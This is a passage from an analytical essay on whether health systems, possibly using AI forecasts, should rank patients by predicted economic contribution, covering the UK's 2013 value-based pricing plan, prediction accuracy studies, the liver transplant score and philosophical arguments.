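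*Incorporating wider societal benefits into estimates of cost per QALY* (Griffin, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) had already reported the same problem when an earlier version of the method was tried on real drugs. Rituximab, given to people with severe rheumatoid arthritis, cost about £16,000 per QALY on health alone. Adding net contribution, based on each patient's age at the start and average quality of life afterwards, raised the figure to £55,914. Recalculating each patient's contribution every six months instead gave £8,895. The higher figure would have ruled the drug out under NICE's usual range at the time, while the lower one was well below that range. For the asthma drug omalizumab, the cost per QALY fell from more than £80,000 to about £57,000 on one calculation and £33,000 on another.

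The second method for rituximab is correct in theory because it follows each simulated patient through time, which avoids the error that averages introduce. This gives some support to scoring people individually. But Griffin and colleagues combined their simulated patients into a single result for the drug, so no real patient's treatment depended on their own score.

Their figures also show how the method scores people with severe illness. On standard drugs, the average arthritis patient could expect 1.9 QALYs over the rest of their life. Their net contribution was worth −10.1 QALYs, for a total of −8.2. Rituximab raised the total to −8.0. A drug that kept these patients alive longer without making them better would have lowered the total further, so the method would have counted their extra survival as a loss.

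The estimates were also cruder than the rest of an appraisal. NICE often recommends a drug for a narrow group, such as people whose arthritis has not responded to two other treatments, while the department's data described everyone with the disease. The reviewers argued that measuring health carefully would hardly matter if a rough estimate of contribution dominated the total. *Incorporating wider societal benefits into estimates of cost per QALY* (Wailoo, 2012) examined an early version of the department's figures, in which contribution ranged from −0.79 to +0.49 QALYs a year, compared with 1 QALY for a year in full health.

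### Why NICE refused, and what happened to its alternative

NICE rejected the plan in January 2014. PharmaTimes' *NICE rejects “wider societal benefit” test for new drugs* (2014) reports that NICE told its board any version would inevitably take age into account, because age affects what people can contribute and what they need. People are most productive when young to middle-aged, even counting caring and other unpaid work. NICE promised to "not allow age itself to tip the balance" against a treatment. Some members of its working party also found the plan hard to reconcile with the NHS's usual position on equity.

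NICE proposed to measure "wider societal impact" instead, meaning how much an illness reduces people's ability to take part in society, regardless of what they produce or consume. It would measure this by the absolute QALY shortfall, which is the number of future QALYs that patients lose to their condition under existing treatment.

*NICE proposes alternative for value based pricing* (Raftery, 2014), a health economist's commentary for the BMJ, called this an ingenious way to block the department's plan. Under that plan, severely disabled people who could not work might have lost priority. The shortfall measure would give them more priority, because they lose so many QALYs to their condition. Drug companies had also worried about treatments that keep patients alive in poor health, which the new measure would not penalise.

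The alternative still depended on age. In an example from NICE's paper, a 70-year-old loses 5 QALYs, half of what they would have had without the condition. If a 20-year-old could otherwise expect 60 QALYs, losing half would mean a shortfall of 30, and a treatment for 20-year-olds would get far more weight. NICE proposed to measure the severity of the illness separately, by the proportion of QALYs lost, which is the same for both patients. Raftery thought this would offset the bias against older people but couldn't tell by how much.

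When NICE consulted the public in 2014, it received about 900 responses from companies, patient groups, academics and others. Only 10 per cent agreed that the absolute shortfall was a reasonable stand-in for a condition's wider impact on society, while 59 per cent disagreed and the rest agreed in part. Raftery (2014), in *NICE and value based pricing*, knew of no other consultation whose questions had been so heavily rejected. In September the board was advised to change nothing in the short term, and Raftery declared value-based pricing dead.

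Parts of the reform survived elsewhere. NICE's current severity weights use both kinds of shortfall, but to measure how ill patients are, not what they could contribute. The government also kept counting patients' economic contribution when assessing its own policies. An impact assessment by the UK government (2017) on controlling medicine prices estimated that £30 million of savings would produce 1,998 extra QALYs, valued at £120 million, or about £60,000 each. It added £28 million for effects such as higher productivity and less need for care.

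Premji and Griffin examined whether the method could produce separate estimates by income or ethnic group, so that officials could see whether a treatment would reduce health inequalities. They concluded that this was not yet possible for the whole calculation, because some of the data sources don't record those characteristics. But a health system with separate figures for rich and poor patients could instead use them to give the rich priority.

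### Two ways to cost lost work

Most economic evaluations that look beyond health count only lost output (productivity costs) and ignore what patients consume, so they do not calculate net contribution. The result depends heavily on which of two methods the analyst uses.

Suppose a worker who costs an employer £40,000 a year in wages and overheads dies at 45 and would otherwise have worked until 65. The human capital method counts everything the worker would have earned until retirement, which is 20 × £40,000, or £800,000 before discounting.

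The friction cost method counts only the output lost until the employer finds a replacement. Analysts have used periods of about 13 weeks for professional jobs and 10 weeks for manual and service jobs. If replacing this worker takes 13 weeks, the loss is £10,000, compared with £800,000 under the other method. At the department's exchange rate, £800,000 is worth more than 13 QALYs and £10,000 about a sixth of one. The two methods would give the same loss for a worker who was off sick for six weeks, but their results differ eightyfold for one who dies.

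Both methods make unrealistic assumptions. The human capital method assumes full employment, so nobody is available to take over the work. The friction cost method assumes the losses end once the employer hires a replacement. But the replacement may have left another job, which that employer must then fill. The losses continue until an unemployed person fills the last vacancy. The true cost therefore probably lies between the two figures, and economists do not know how long these chains of vacancies usually are.

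The British plan resembled the human capital method, because it credited patients with production for as long as they were well enough to work. The scenario makes the same assumption, since the hospital prefers the engineer because of twenty years of forecast earnings. But the engineer's employer would probably hire another engineer within a few months, and the friction cost method would count only those months of work as lost. The disabled brother may find it much harder to replace his carer, but both methods often leave out unpaid work.

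Counting productivity costs can also make a good treatment look bad, a problem that *The Working Dead* (Bührer, Sutherland and Galactionova, 2025) calls a productivity trap. Some analysts count lost work only while patients are alive, so a patient who dies stops adding to the losses, while one who survives but is too ill to work adds more every year. In the paper's example, a breast cancer treatment that gives patients 1.3 more years of life appears to increase productivity losses by about £20,000. The three researchers work for the drug company Roche, which has an interest in the answer, but the error is real. They suggest counting the work that a treatment makes possible, or comparing all patients with the general population so that work lost to early death is also counted.

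Neither correction would help such a patient under the department's plan. Someone who survives but cannot work produces little and still needs food, housing and care, so each extra year reduces their net contribution.

### Which health systems count lost work

In health economics, the perspective of an evaluation is the choice of which costs and effects to include. A health-system perspective counts patients' health and the cost of their care. A societal perspective adds effects on the rest of the economy, including lost work.

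Countries differ on which costs and effects to count when assessing treatments. OHE (2009) reported that Sweden's medicines pricing agency recommended a societal perspective, covering all relevant costs of treatment and illness. Canada's guidelines started from the costs of the public health system and allowed analysts to consider others likely to affect the results substantially. Either country may have changed its rules since then. NICE normally counts only health effects and costs to the NHS and social services, although its committees can consider wider effects in unusual cases.

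*Appropriate perspectives for health care decisions*, a paper from the University of York's Centre for Health Economics, argues that NICE's narrow approach is appropriate if the aim is to improve health, the measure of health is adequate and the budget is fixed. Under those conditions, funding a drug because it gets people back to work uses money that could have made other patients healthier. The argument weakens if some of the extra output returns to the health service through taxes.

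Calls to widen the British perspective have grown since 2025, but the proposals differ. *The case for adopting a broader perspective on value in Health Technology Assessment* (Radu and colleagues, 2026, published by OHE) includes lost productivity and leisure among the effects a societal perspective may cover. This comes closest to the 2013 plan because it concerns what patients and the people around them lose through illness.

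*Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* (2026), from the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, argues that paying more for medicines attracts investment, clinical trials and skilled jobs. It puts the industry's contribution to the economy at £17.6 billion a year. This would be a reason to favour a medicine based on where a company spends its money, regardless of a patient's own productivity.

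Counting lost work for a whole disease doesn't have to harm patients without jobs. Suppose half the people with a disease could return to work if they had an expensive drug. The value of their work might make the drug cost-effective, and once the NHS approves it, the other half can have it too. But people lose out if their disease mostly affects those who are not working. A treatment for slipped discs would gain an advantage over one for nursing home residents, even if both improved health by the same amount for the same price.

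### Scoring individual patients

An AI system could replace the department's 20,496 cells with a separate estimate for each patient. People with the disease would no longer share the benefit of an average. The following invented example applies the department's conversion to two people and ignores displaced treatments, which would be the same for both.

Patients A and B would each gain 2 QALYs from a treatment that costs £50,000, so counting only health, treating either one costs £25,000 per QALY. If treated, A is expected to contribute a net £60,000 to the economy, while B is expected to consume £30,000 more than they produce.

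| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs of health | 2 | 2 |
| Net economic contribution | +£60,000 | −£30,000 |
| **At £60,000 per QALY** | | |
| Adjusted QALYs | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cost per adjusted QALY | £16,667 | £33,333 |
| **At £30,000 per QALY** | | |
| Adjusted QALYs | 4 | 1 |
| Cost per adjusted QALY | £12,500 | £50,000 |

At the department's exchange rate, B's treatment costs twice as much per adjusted QALY as A's, although both patients would get the same health for the same money. B's treatment would still fall within NICE's present range of £25,000 to £35,000. But the exchange rate has no obviously correct value. If an official halved it to £30,000 per QALY, B's treatment would cost four times as much per adjusted QALY as A's and be far above the range, even though nothing about B or the forecasts had changed.

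If both patients gain the same amount of health, A ranks first at any exchange rate. But when B has more to gain, the order can depend on the rate. Suppose B would gain 4 QALYs from the treatment and A would still gain 2. At £60,000 per QALY, B scores 3.5 and A scores 3, so B comes first. At £30,000, B scores 3 and A scores 4, so the hospital treats A, who would gain half as much health as B.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that the NHS can produce an extra QALY for about £13,000, so someone could argue for a still lower rate, with £13,000 of a patient's output worth one QALY. This would be true only if the money went to the NHS, and most of what people produce goes elsewhere. A system that used this rate would value B's expected consumption at −2.3 QALYs, which outweighs the 2 QALYs of health that B would gain. B's total would be negative, so the system would advise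 against treating B even if the treatment were free.

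## Predicting one patient's future productivity

The net contributions of patients A and B were given, but a real system would have to forecast each patient's. The British plan of 2013 avoided individual forecasts by using averages for patients with the same disease, age band and sex. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out across a group, so an average can be right for the group even when it is wrong about nearly everyone in it, but these errors don't cancel out when a hospital uses the forecast to choose between two people.

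### From records to a cut-off

Developers would first have to decide what to predict. In the opening case, they would predict how much the engineer and the carer will each earn over twenty years if the hospital treats them. A forecast of net contribution would also have to cover unpaid work and consumption. Both forecasts depend on how long the patient lives, which is itself hard to predict. Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of MIT lecture slides, summarises a study that estimated Medicare patients' risk of dying within a year. Fewer than one in ten of those who died had a predicted risk above 50 per cent, and 45 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk 1 per cent survived the year.

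The developers would then need records. Several European countries keep national registers of jobs, pay, benefits and family events, which researchers already use to study how lives unfold. The developers would train the model on people whose later lives are already known. To forecast twenty years of earnings in 2026, they could give the model only the records that existed in 2006 and adjust it until its forecasts came as close as possible to what those people had earned by 2026. A new patient would get the forecast that best fits past people with similar records.

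The resulting score ought to come with a margin of error. Suppose the model forecasts £900,000 for the engineer and £600,000 for the carer, each give or take £400,000. The engineer might earn as little as £500,000 and the carer as much as £1 million. Ranking patients by score alone puts the engineer first despite this overlap.

The number of treatments available sets the cut-off. If a hospital can treat 30 patients out of 100, the cut-off falls between the 30th and 31st scores, which may be only a few pounds apart. A mistake in either patient's employment record could then determine which of the two gets treated.

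### How predictable individual lives are

Sociologists tested the predictability of lives in a 2017 competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the study it used, which had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years and interviewed them six times. Competitors received data from each child's birth to age 9 and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams took part and that even the best predictions were not very accurate. They were only slightly better than those of a simple formula that used four variables chosen by an expert.

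Six outcomes are too few to show whether some parts of life are easier to predict than others, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) predicted 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each. It measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average.

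Household income was among the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.53. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to forecast economic contribution, but it concerns a whole household's income six years ahead, not one person's earnings over twenty years. For the most predictable tenth of outcomes, complex methods typically raised R² by only 0.06 over a model with a single variable. Cantrell and colleagues note that newer methods might do better.

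Forecasts of individual careers have mostly been weaker. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) used the records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long a newly unemployed person would stay out of work, and reached an R² of 0.15. *Rags or Riches?*, a conference paper from August 2026, used people's early-life circumstances to predict outcomes such as adult poverty in five rich countries. Its R² was at most 0.35 and often much lower.

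A hospital choosing between two patients needs to know how often the one with the higher forecast would do better. If forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves, the probability for two people picked at random is ½ + arcsin(√R²) ÷ π, with the angle in radians. Real incomes and spells of unemployment fit this assumption only roughly, so the percentages below are approximate.

| Forecast | R² | Chance of putting two people in the right order |
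|---|---|---|
| No useful information | 0 | 50% |
| Median outcome in Cantrell and colleagues | 0.03 | 56% |
| Length of unemployment in Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues | 0.15 | 63% |
| Household income in Cantrell and colleagues | 0.53 | 76% |

Even with the best of these forecasts, the hospital would choose the less productive patient about one time in four. It would make this mistake more often when two patients had similar scores, as patients near a cut-off do.

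An 18-year-old's future productivity would also be harder to predict than a 40-year-old's, because a system would know much less about the younger patient. In *Social Rigidity Across and Within Generations*, Zheng and Cheng (2025) used about 4,000 facts about people's backgrounds and early lives to forecast their wages, income and occupation in mid-life. The forecasts were 10 to 50 per cent better than assuming everyone would be average, and adding information about people's early careers improved them significantly.

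Kuikka (2026), in *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment*, found that models looked accurate overall because they were right about people with jobs, but they were wrong about most of the unemployed. If, for example, 90 per cent of a group have jobs, a model that predicts a job for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time but identifies none of the unemployed.

Larger datasets have helped with some outcomes. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) built a model called life2vec from the registers of Denmark's six million inhabitants. It treats a life as a text in which each event, such as a new job, a pay rise or a diagnosis, is a sentence. Given eight years of records, it predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years with a score of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was 11 per cent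 better than the best competing method. The researchers concluded that detailed data make accurate individual predictions possible. They tested predictions of early death, answers to personality questions and emigration. They used income as an input but did not report forecasts of earnings.

A Dutch competition suggests that bigger registers are not enough to predict individual lives accurately. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. The best model trained on the registers, with about four million people, found 64 per cent of those who did, and only 55 per cent of the people it picked out had a child. Two newer kinds of model, one of them a language model, did slightly worse than an older method based on decision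 trees. Adding more than about 100,000 people to the training data hardly improved the predictions.

Models trained on survey data from fewer than 1,000 people produced better forecasts than those trained on the registers, largely because the survey data included whether people intended to have children. Asking patients about their career plans might similarly improve forecasts of their earnings, but patients who know that treatment depends on their answers have a strong reason to exaggerate.

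*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted a language model to forecast people's lives, using the life histories of 65,606 people in a German survey. The model correctly predicted the next event in a person's life, such as a marriage or a change of job, 62 per cent of the time. It got both the event and the person's age right 35 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the next best model. When it predicted the rest of a person's recorded life, 23 years on average, the result needed about eight corrections to match what happened. The model produces a single future with no reliable measure of its uncertainty, and Liu and colleagues consider such a measure essential before anyone applies the model to individuals.

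Researchers disagree about how much better such forecasts can become. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) argues that many outcomes will remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) replies that nobody can tell whether forecasts have reached their limit, because the limit depends on what information is available. Sivak and colleagues tried to estimate such a limit by simulating the role of chance in conception and pregnancy. Chance prevented perfect prediction in the simulation, but real models were much less accurate than the simulated limit. Better data might therefore improve earnings forecasts too, but the case for using a forecast in a hospital now has to rest on its current accuracy.

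### Spending as a stand-in for illness

An accurate forecast can still rank patients wrongly if it predicts the wrong thing. Developers often have to use a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quantity that matters. The best-known medical example comes from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, parts of which Autor reproduces. They examined an algorithm that chose American patients for a programme of extra care. Patients in the top 3 per cent of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others with above-average scores.

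The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. The researchers' possible explanations for the lower costs include poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

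Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically. The researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent. The algorithm did not use patients' race, so deleting race from the data could not have prevented the disparity.

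Wages have a similar weakness as a measure of contribution. The carer in the opening case has no recent pay, so a model trained on wages would predict little pay for the next twenty years. That prediction could be exactly right and still leave out all the work the carer does for the disabled brother, which the public may have to pay for if the carer dies.

Wages also reflect what employers were willing to pay, including any discrimination. Liu and colleagues' model reproduced the gap between men's and women's incomes. After a child's birth, men's predicted income kept rising, while women's fell sharply and recovered slowly over the following decade. Better forecasts of pay would reproduce this gap more closely, and a hospital that ranked patients by them would tend to put mothers behind fathers. Hiding a patient's sex from the model would probably not help much, because part-time work after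 a birth strongly suggests that the patient is a woman.

In the American programme, the researchers could compare spending with diagnoses and blood tests in the same patients' records. A system that ranks patients by contribution has no comparable check, because registers don't record how many hours someone spends caring for a brother or what those hours are worth.

### The British liver score

Britain already uses predictions of individual patients' medical benefit, though not their economic contribution, to allocate donor livers. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe how a decision about data disadvantaged younger patients.

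Since 2018, an algorithm has compared patients on a national waiting list whenever a liver becomes available. It uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to predict how long the patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if they decline, it goes to the patient with the next-highest score.

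The algorithm counts only the first five years after the decision, because its developers lacked data for longer periods. Counting later years as well should favor younger patients, since they have more years to gain.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 40 years with a transplant and 6 without, while a 60-year-old would live 15 years with one and 2 without. The younger patient would gain 34 years and the older one 13. But the score counts only the first five years, and in that period both might be expected to live about 4.5 years with a transplant, since some patients die early. If the 30-year-old is expected to live 4 of those years without a transplant and the 60-year-old 2, the younger patient scores 0.5 and the older one 2.5, so the older patient gets the liver.

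The limit gives nearly everyone about 4.5 years with a transplant, so the algorithm mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a new liver. The main argument for introducing it was that it would also consider how well patients did after the transplant.

A patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the algorithm came into use. It objected that the limit underestimated what younger patients would gain, and that the plan ignored how a long wait affects their careers, families and contribution to society. The group was appealing to social value on behalf of younger patients as a whole, not just the most productive of them.

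The algorithm also wrongly predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different data, so the error was hard to see in either model alone. For about three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. A revision in 2022 corrected this but kept the five-year limit.

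The public learned about the age problem in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She had discovered by accident that an algorithm would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no right of appeal. The NHS repeatedly told her that she would not understand how it worked. She eventually found an online calculator, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, that showed her how her age affected her score. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

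NHS Blood and Transplant replied that this was incorrect. Over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 by other routes. Those figures disprove the claim that young patients could never get a liver through the score, but they don't show that it treated them fairly, because they leave out how many were waiting and how ill they became before an offer arrived. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in *The Lancet* that confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

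The limit was still in place in 2024. The NHS's Liver Advisory Group can change it, but had not yet published the minutes of its meeting that May. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting data over longer periods, or adjusting the algorithm so that the ages of recipients match a goal society has agreed on.

A forecast of earnings would have the same problem if developers had only five years of follow-up data. A medical student would score below a bus driver, and a parent at home with small children would score close to zero, even if the student and the parent later had long careers.

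### Objections to deciding by prediction

Narayanan and colleagues see the liver score as one case of a wider problem. In an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, they argued that decisions based on predictions about people have recurring flaws and that institutions should reject them in many cases. Developers predict what they have data on, such as five-year survival, instead of what they care about. Officials and the public then look for unfairness in the inputs, although the choice of what to predict often matters more.

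Narayanan and colleagues also argue that relying on prediction favours moral aims that are easy to calculate. A computer can add up years of life, but no committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. A health system can therefore end up pursuing the greatest total benefit without anyone having debated whether it should. They do not reject that aim, but think the public should decide whether to adopt it.

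Their objection to the liver score is limited because someone has to choose among many patients within hours, health is easier to predict than crime, and follow-up studies found that the algorithm saved more lives than the system it replaced. Only the first of these points applies to ranking by contribution. Earnings over decades are hard to predict, and putting the more productive patient first doesn't save more lives.

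One reader of the article replied that every system with too few livers needs rules, and that the earlier British rule was also a statistical formula. The reader also cited research suggesting that young patients with cancer do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, which would make some of the differences between patients medically reasonable. This is a good answer to anyone who opposes prediction itself, since a doctor who chooses between two patients is also predicting.

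Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, makes a case for prediction. In a simulation with 500 imaginary patients, 50 scans and 30 monitored beds, giving resources to the patients expected to benefit most produced 18 to 25 per cent more benefit than giving them to anyone above a fixed level of risk. Both methods used equally accurate predictions. But the simulation compared the methods on the quantity that one of them was designed to maximise, so it gives little evidence about real hospitals. It also measured medical benefit rather than economic contribution.

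Better forecasts may not be the best use of money either. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied programmes that look for the people in greatest need. They found that when forecasts are of ordinary quality, assessing more people usually does more good than an equal-sized improvement in R², unless the extra assessments cost much more. A hospital with too few treatments faces a different problem, but it should also compare the cost of a better forecast with the cost of treating more patients.

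### How many refusals would be mistaken

In *AI, Wicked Problems, and Health Care Distributive Justice*, published on the Blog of the APA, the Michigan State University philosopher Leonard Fleck considers a purely medical forecast. CAR T-cell therapy, which re-engineers a patient's own immune cells to attack advanced blood cancer, costs $475,000 before any treatment for side effects. About 30 per cent of patients die within a year, while the rest gain one to four years. Fleck imagines an AI system that identifies those who will die within a year with 90 per cent confidence, so that the health system can deny them the therapy and spend the money on the 77 million Americans who have poor insurance or none.

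Suppose that the system is right about 90 per cent of patients in each group. Out of 100 patients, it makes the following decisions.

| | Would die within a year despite treatment | Would survive the year if treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Treated | 3 | 63 | 66 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The system refuses 34 patients, and 7 of them, about 21 per cent, would have survived the year with treatment. That share is about twice the error rate because more patients would survive than die. If only 10 patients in 100 were going to die within the year, the same system would refuse 9 of them and 9 of the other 90, so half of its refusals would be wrong.

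The 34 refusals would save about $16 million, which could buy many more years of life for people without insurance. Fleck calls this a wicked problem because every choice is ethically troubling, and he leaves readers to decide whether they would accept the arrangement for themselves.

Forecasts of employment are much less accurate than Fleck's imagined test. About 15 per cent of the German jobseekers stayed unemployed for more than a year. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues selected the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment, which included 56 per cent of the long-term unemployed. Out of 1,000 jobseekers, they would select 250, including 84 of the 150 long-term unemployed. The other 166, two-thirds of those selected, would not be unemployed long-term.

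This result is useful to an employment office because it can offer extra help to all 250 people, and those who didn't need it lose nothing. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues explicitly assume that such false alarms do no harm. A hospital that refused treatment to everyone on the same list would be acting on a wrong prediction for 166 of them.

### Errors that leave no trace

A hospital using Fleck's system would see only part of the table. It would know that 63 of its 66 treated patients had survived the year, a success rate of 95 per cent. The 34 refused patients have advanced cancer, and if they die within the year, their deaths would seem to confirm that the system was right. The hospital's records would not distinguish the 7 who could have lived from the other 27. Fleck likewise writes that we would not know who had suffered from the errors.

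Mistakes in forecasts of contribution would go undetected in the same way, because a patient who dies for lack of treatment earns nothing afterwards. If developers later retrained the model on records that included these patients, it would score similar patients even lower. Leaving the dead out would not solve the problem, since the model would then learn mostly from patients with high scores.

Past decisions about care have skewed a medical model's predictions before. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma at lower risk of complications. The pattern in the data was real, but only because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care. Researchers noticed this before anyone used the model. A hospital that relied on it might have withdrawn the care that was keeping those patients safe.

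To measure the model's mistakes directly, a hospital would have to give scarce treatment to some patients whose scores were too low to qualify, preferably chosen at random, and track their later productivity. It could also test the model on records from before the ranking began, but these become less useful as medicine and the labour market change.

### Forecasts from a labour market that may not last

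A model that forecasts twenty years of earnings has to learn from careers that began at least twenty years ago. Even short forecasts can become less accurate when conditions change. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained their model on data on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who lost theirs in 2015. They chose these years partly to avoid major labour market reforms, and they warn that social forecasts are often vulnerable to change over time.

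Cabezas and Montorsi (2025), in *Life Sequence Transformer*, trained a model on 1.65 million Italian work histories and ran into a related problem. When early versions projected careers beyond the years in the training data, the results quickly became incoherent. The researchers fixed this by changing how the model represented age and calendar years. This helped the model continue familiar patterns, but it could not provide information about kinds of work that did not yet exist.

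AI could change the labour market more than the reforms that the German researchers avoided. The engineer's high forecast is based on engineers who never had to compete with AI systems. If such systems take over much of engineering in the 2030s, the forecast will be far too high. The carer's forecast may be too low if in-person care keeps its value. Retraining the model each year would help only after the change had begun to affect pay. Nobody could fully check a forecast made in 2026 until 2046.

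If AI took over most paid work, most adults would produce little that the formula counts, but they would still need food, housing and care. The British plan would have counted every extra year of such a life as a cost. In 2013 that was mainly a problem for pensioners and people too ill to work, but with widespread automation it would also apply to healthy 30-year-olds.

By then, the country might be much richer and able to afford treatment for more patients, while the formula counted the survival of most of them as a loss. Officials could avoid this by including income from the companies and machines people own, but the owners would then get priority for treatment.

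## Whether a patient's usefulness to others should count

Even a perfect forecast of what patients will contribute would not settle whether a hospital should act on it. Philosophers usually assume the forecast is right when they consider this question. Dan Brock (2003), in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits*, discusses a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A hospital can use a scarce medicine to save either two patients or one surgeon, who will then save five other people. Choosing the surgeon would save six lives instead of two.

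### Benefits to others and benefits other than health

The five people benefit indirectly, because the hospital treated someone else, but what they gain is still health. The Surgeon case therefore tests only whether benefits to third parties should count. Brock uses a more unusual case to test whether benefits other than health should count. Two patients have the same disease, and the medicine would cure either of them, but it would also make one of them very wise, by a process nobody understands. The wisdom is a direct benefit, because the patient receives it, but it is not a health benefit.

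| | Goes to the patient treated (direct) | Reaches someone else (indirect) |
|---|---|---|
| **Health** | The surgeon's own recovery | The lives of the surgeon's five patients |
| **Other than health** | Wisdom, or higher pay | The taxes the patient later pays |

Earnings fall into both boxes of the bottom row. The engineer in the opening case would keep most of a future salary and pay the rest in tax, so a hospital that ranked patients by earnings would favour the engineer partly for money that nobody else receives. The 2013 British plan excluded that money by counting only net contribution.

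Writers disagree about how to separate direct from indirect benefits. Brock bases the distinction on purpose. When a health service opens a clinic, better care for local people is a direct benefit, while the hospital cafeteria's profit from extra customers is an indirect one, however soon it comes. Jessica du Toit and Joseph Millum (2016), in *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?*, object that anyone can redescribe a purpose. If the hospital treats the surgeon to save as many lives as possible, the five later lives become a direct benefit. A drug's purpose is also unclear from its history, since a company may develop a cancer drug to shrink tumours, prolong lives or make money. They prefer the simpler test in the table, which depends on who receives the treatment.

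### The case for counting them

Brock mostly opposes counting indirect benefits when a hospital chooses between patients, but he gives a fair account of the argument for it. Nearly everyone agrees that the consequences of a choice matter morally, even if they think other things matter too. A benefit is just as real when it goes to a third party or is something other than health. A hospital that ignores such benefits will sometimes choose the worse outcome without knowing it, so anyone who wants to exclude them has to give a reason.

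In a 1969 paper on scarce life-saving treatment, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher wrote that society "invests" the treatment in one person rather than another and may therefore consider the likely return (quoted in Braio, *Understanding Triage*). This assumes that the treatment belongs to society. Marc Basson, a utilitarian whom Braio also discusses, defends the assumption by pointing out that governments and charities pay for most of its development and staffing.

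Rescher restated his view in a 1986 newspaper article, *Whose Life Should We Save When Technology Is Scarce?* He proposed scoring patients on life expectancy, family role, potential contributions and past service, with equal weight for medical and non-medical factors. All else being equal, a mother of four would go ahead of a middle-aged bachelor. The patients with the most points would then enter a lottery, because Rescher thought any scoring system was imperfect. His example of a valuable contributor is a surgeon who will save many lives, but he would judge contribution by age, talent and training, which would also cover the engineer.

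In *Giving priority to good people*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, Will Crouch (2012) assumes that all lives have equal value in themselves. He imagines two people drowning, a factory worker and a medical researcher whose coming breakthrough will save tens of thousands of lives. Crouch would save the researcher, because he sees this as a choice between one life and thousands. By the same reasoning, he would have health services spend more on people whose occupations do more good. One reader replied that factory workers produce the surplus that pays for medical research. If so, a score based on occupation would credit the researcher with work that many other people made possible.

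Du Toit and Millum argue more narrowly that a benefit should not be discounted just because it is indirect. In their main example, patients C and D need the same life-saving treatment. D has a sick child, E, whom only D can nurse, so E will die if D does. A hospital choosing between C and D would ignore E's life if it counted only direct benefits. Du Toit and Millum leave open whether economic benefits should count, and whether many very small benefits can outweigh a large one. A reader could therefore accept their argument and still reject ranking patients by economic contribution.

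Persad and du Toit (2019), in *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, go further and argue that other benefits should count equally with health, though they are writing about health policy, not choices between two patients. They argue that health cannot always come first, since people reasonably risk their lives on the road to get to school. In one example, spraying pesticide against an infectious disease costs $10,000 per QALY. Combining the spraying with environmental work costs $12,000 per QALY but also produces $4,000 of other benefits, such as better harvests. A ministry that considers only health will choose spraying alone, although the combined programme has a net cost of $8,000 per QALY.

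Persad and du Toit draw on Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Sigurd Lauridsen, who argued in 2010 that interests should be weighed by their urgency, whether or not they concern health. Basic education can be as urgent as medical care, but a modest addition to income usually is not. Persad and du Toit quote the pair as saying that health services should generally not ignore the needs of unemployed people in order to give productive people better treatment. One of the main arguments for considering benefits other than health is therefore, in ordinary cases, an argument against rationing treatment by predicted economic contribution.

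### Treating patients as mere means

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means to an end. Kamm applies this to rationing. If a hospital prefers employed patients for the sake of the economy, Kamm argues, it wrongs the unemployed patients by turning them away only because they are not useful. It does not wrong the employed patients, who want the treatment and get it. Du Toit and Millum quote Kamm's objection that "we consider whether he could be of use to us and reject him" when he is not.

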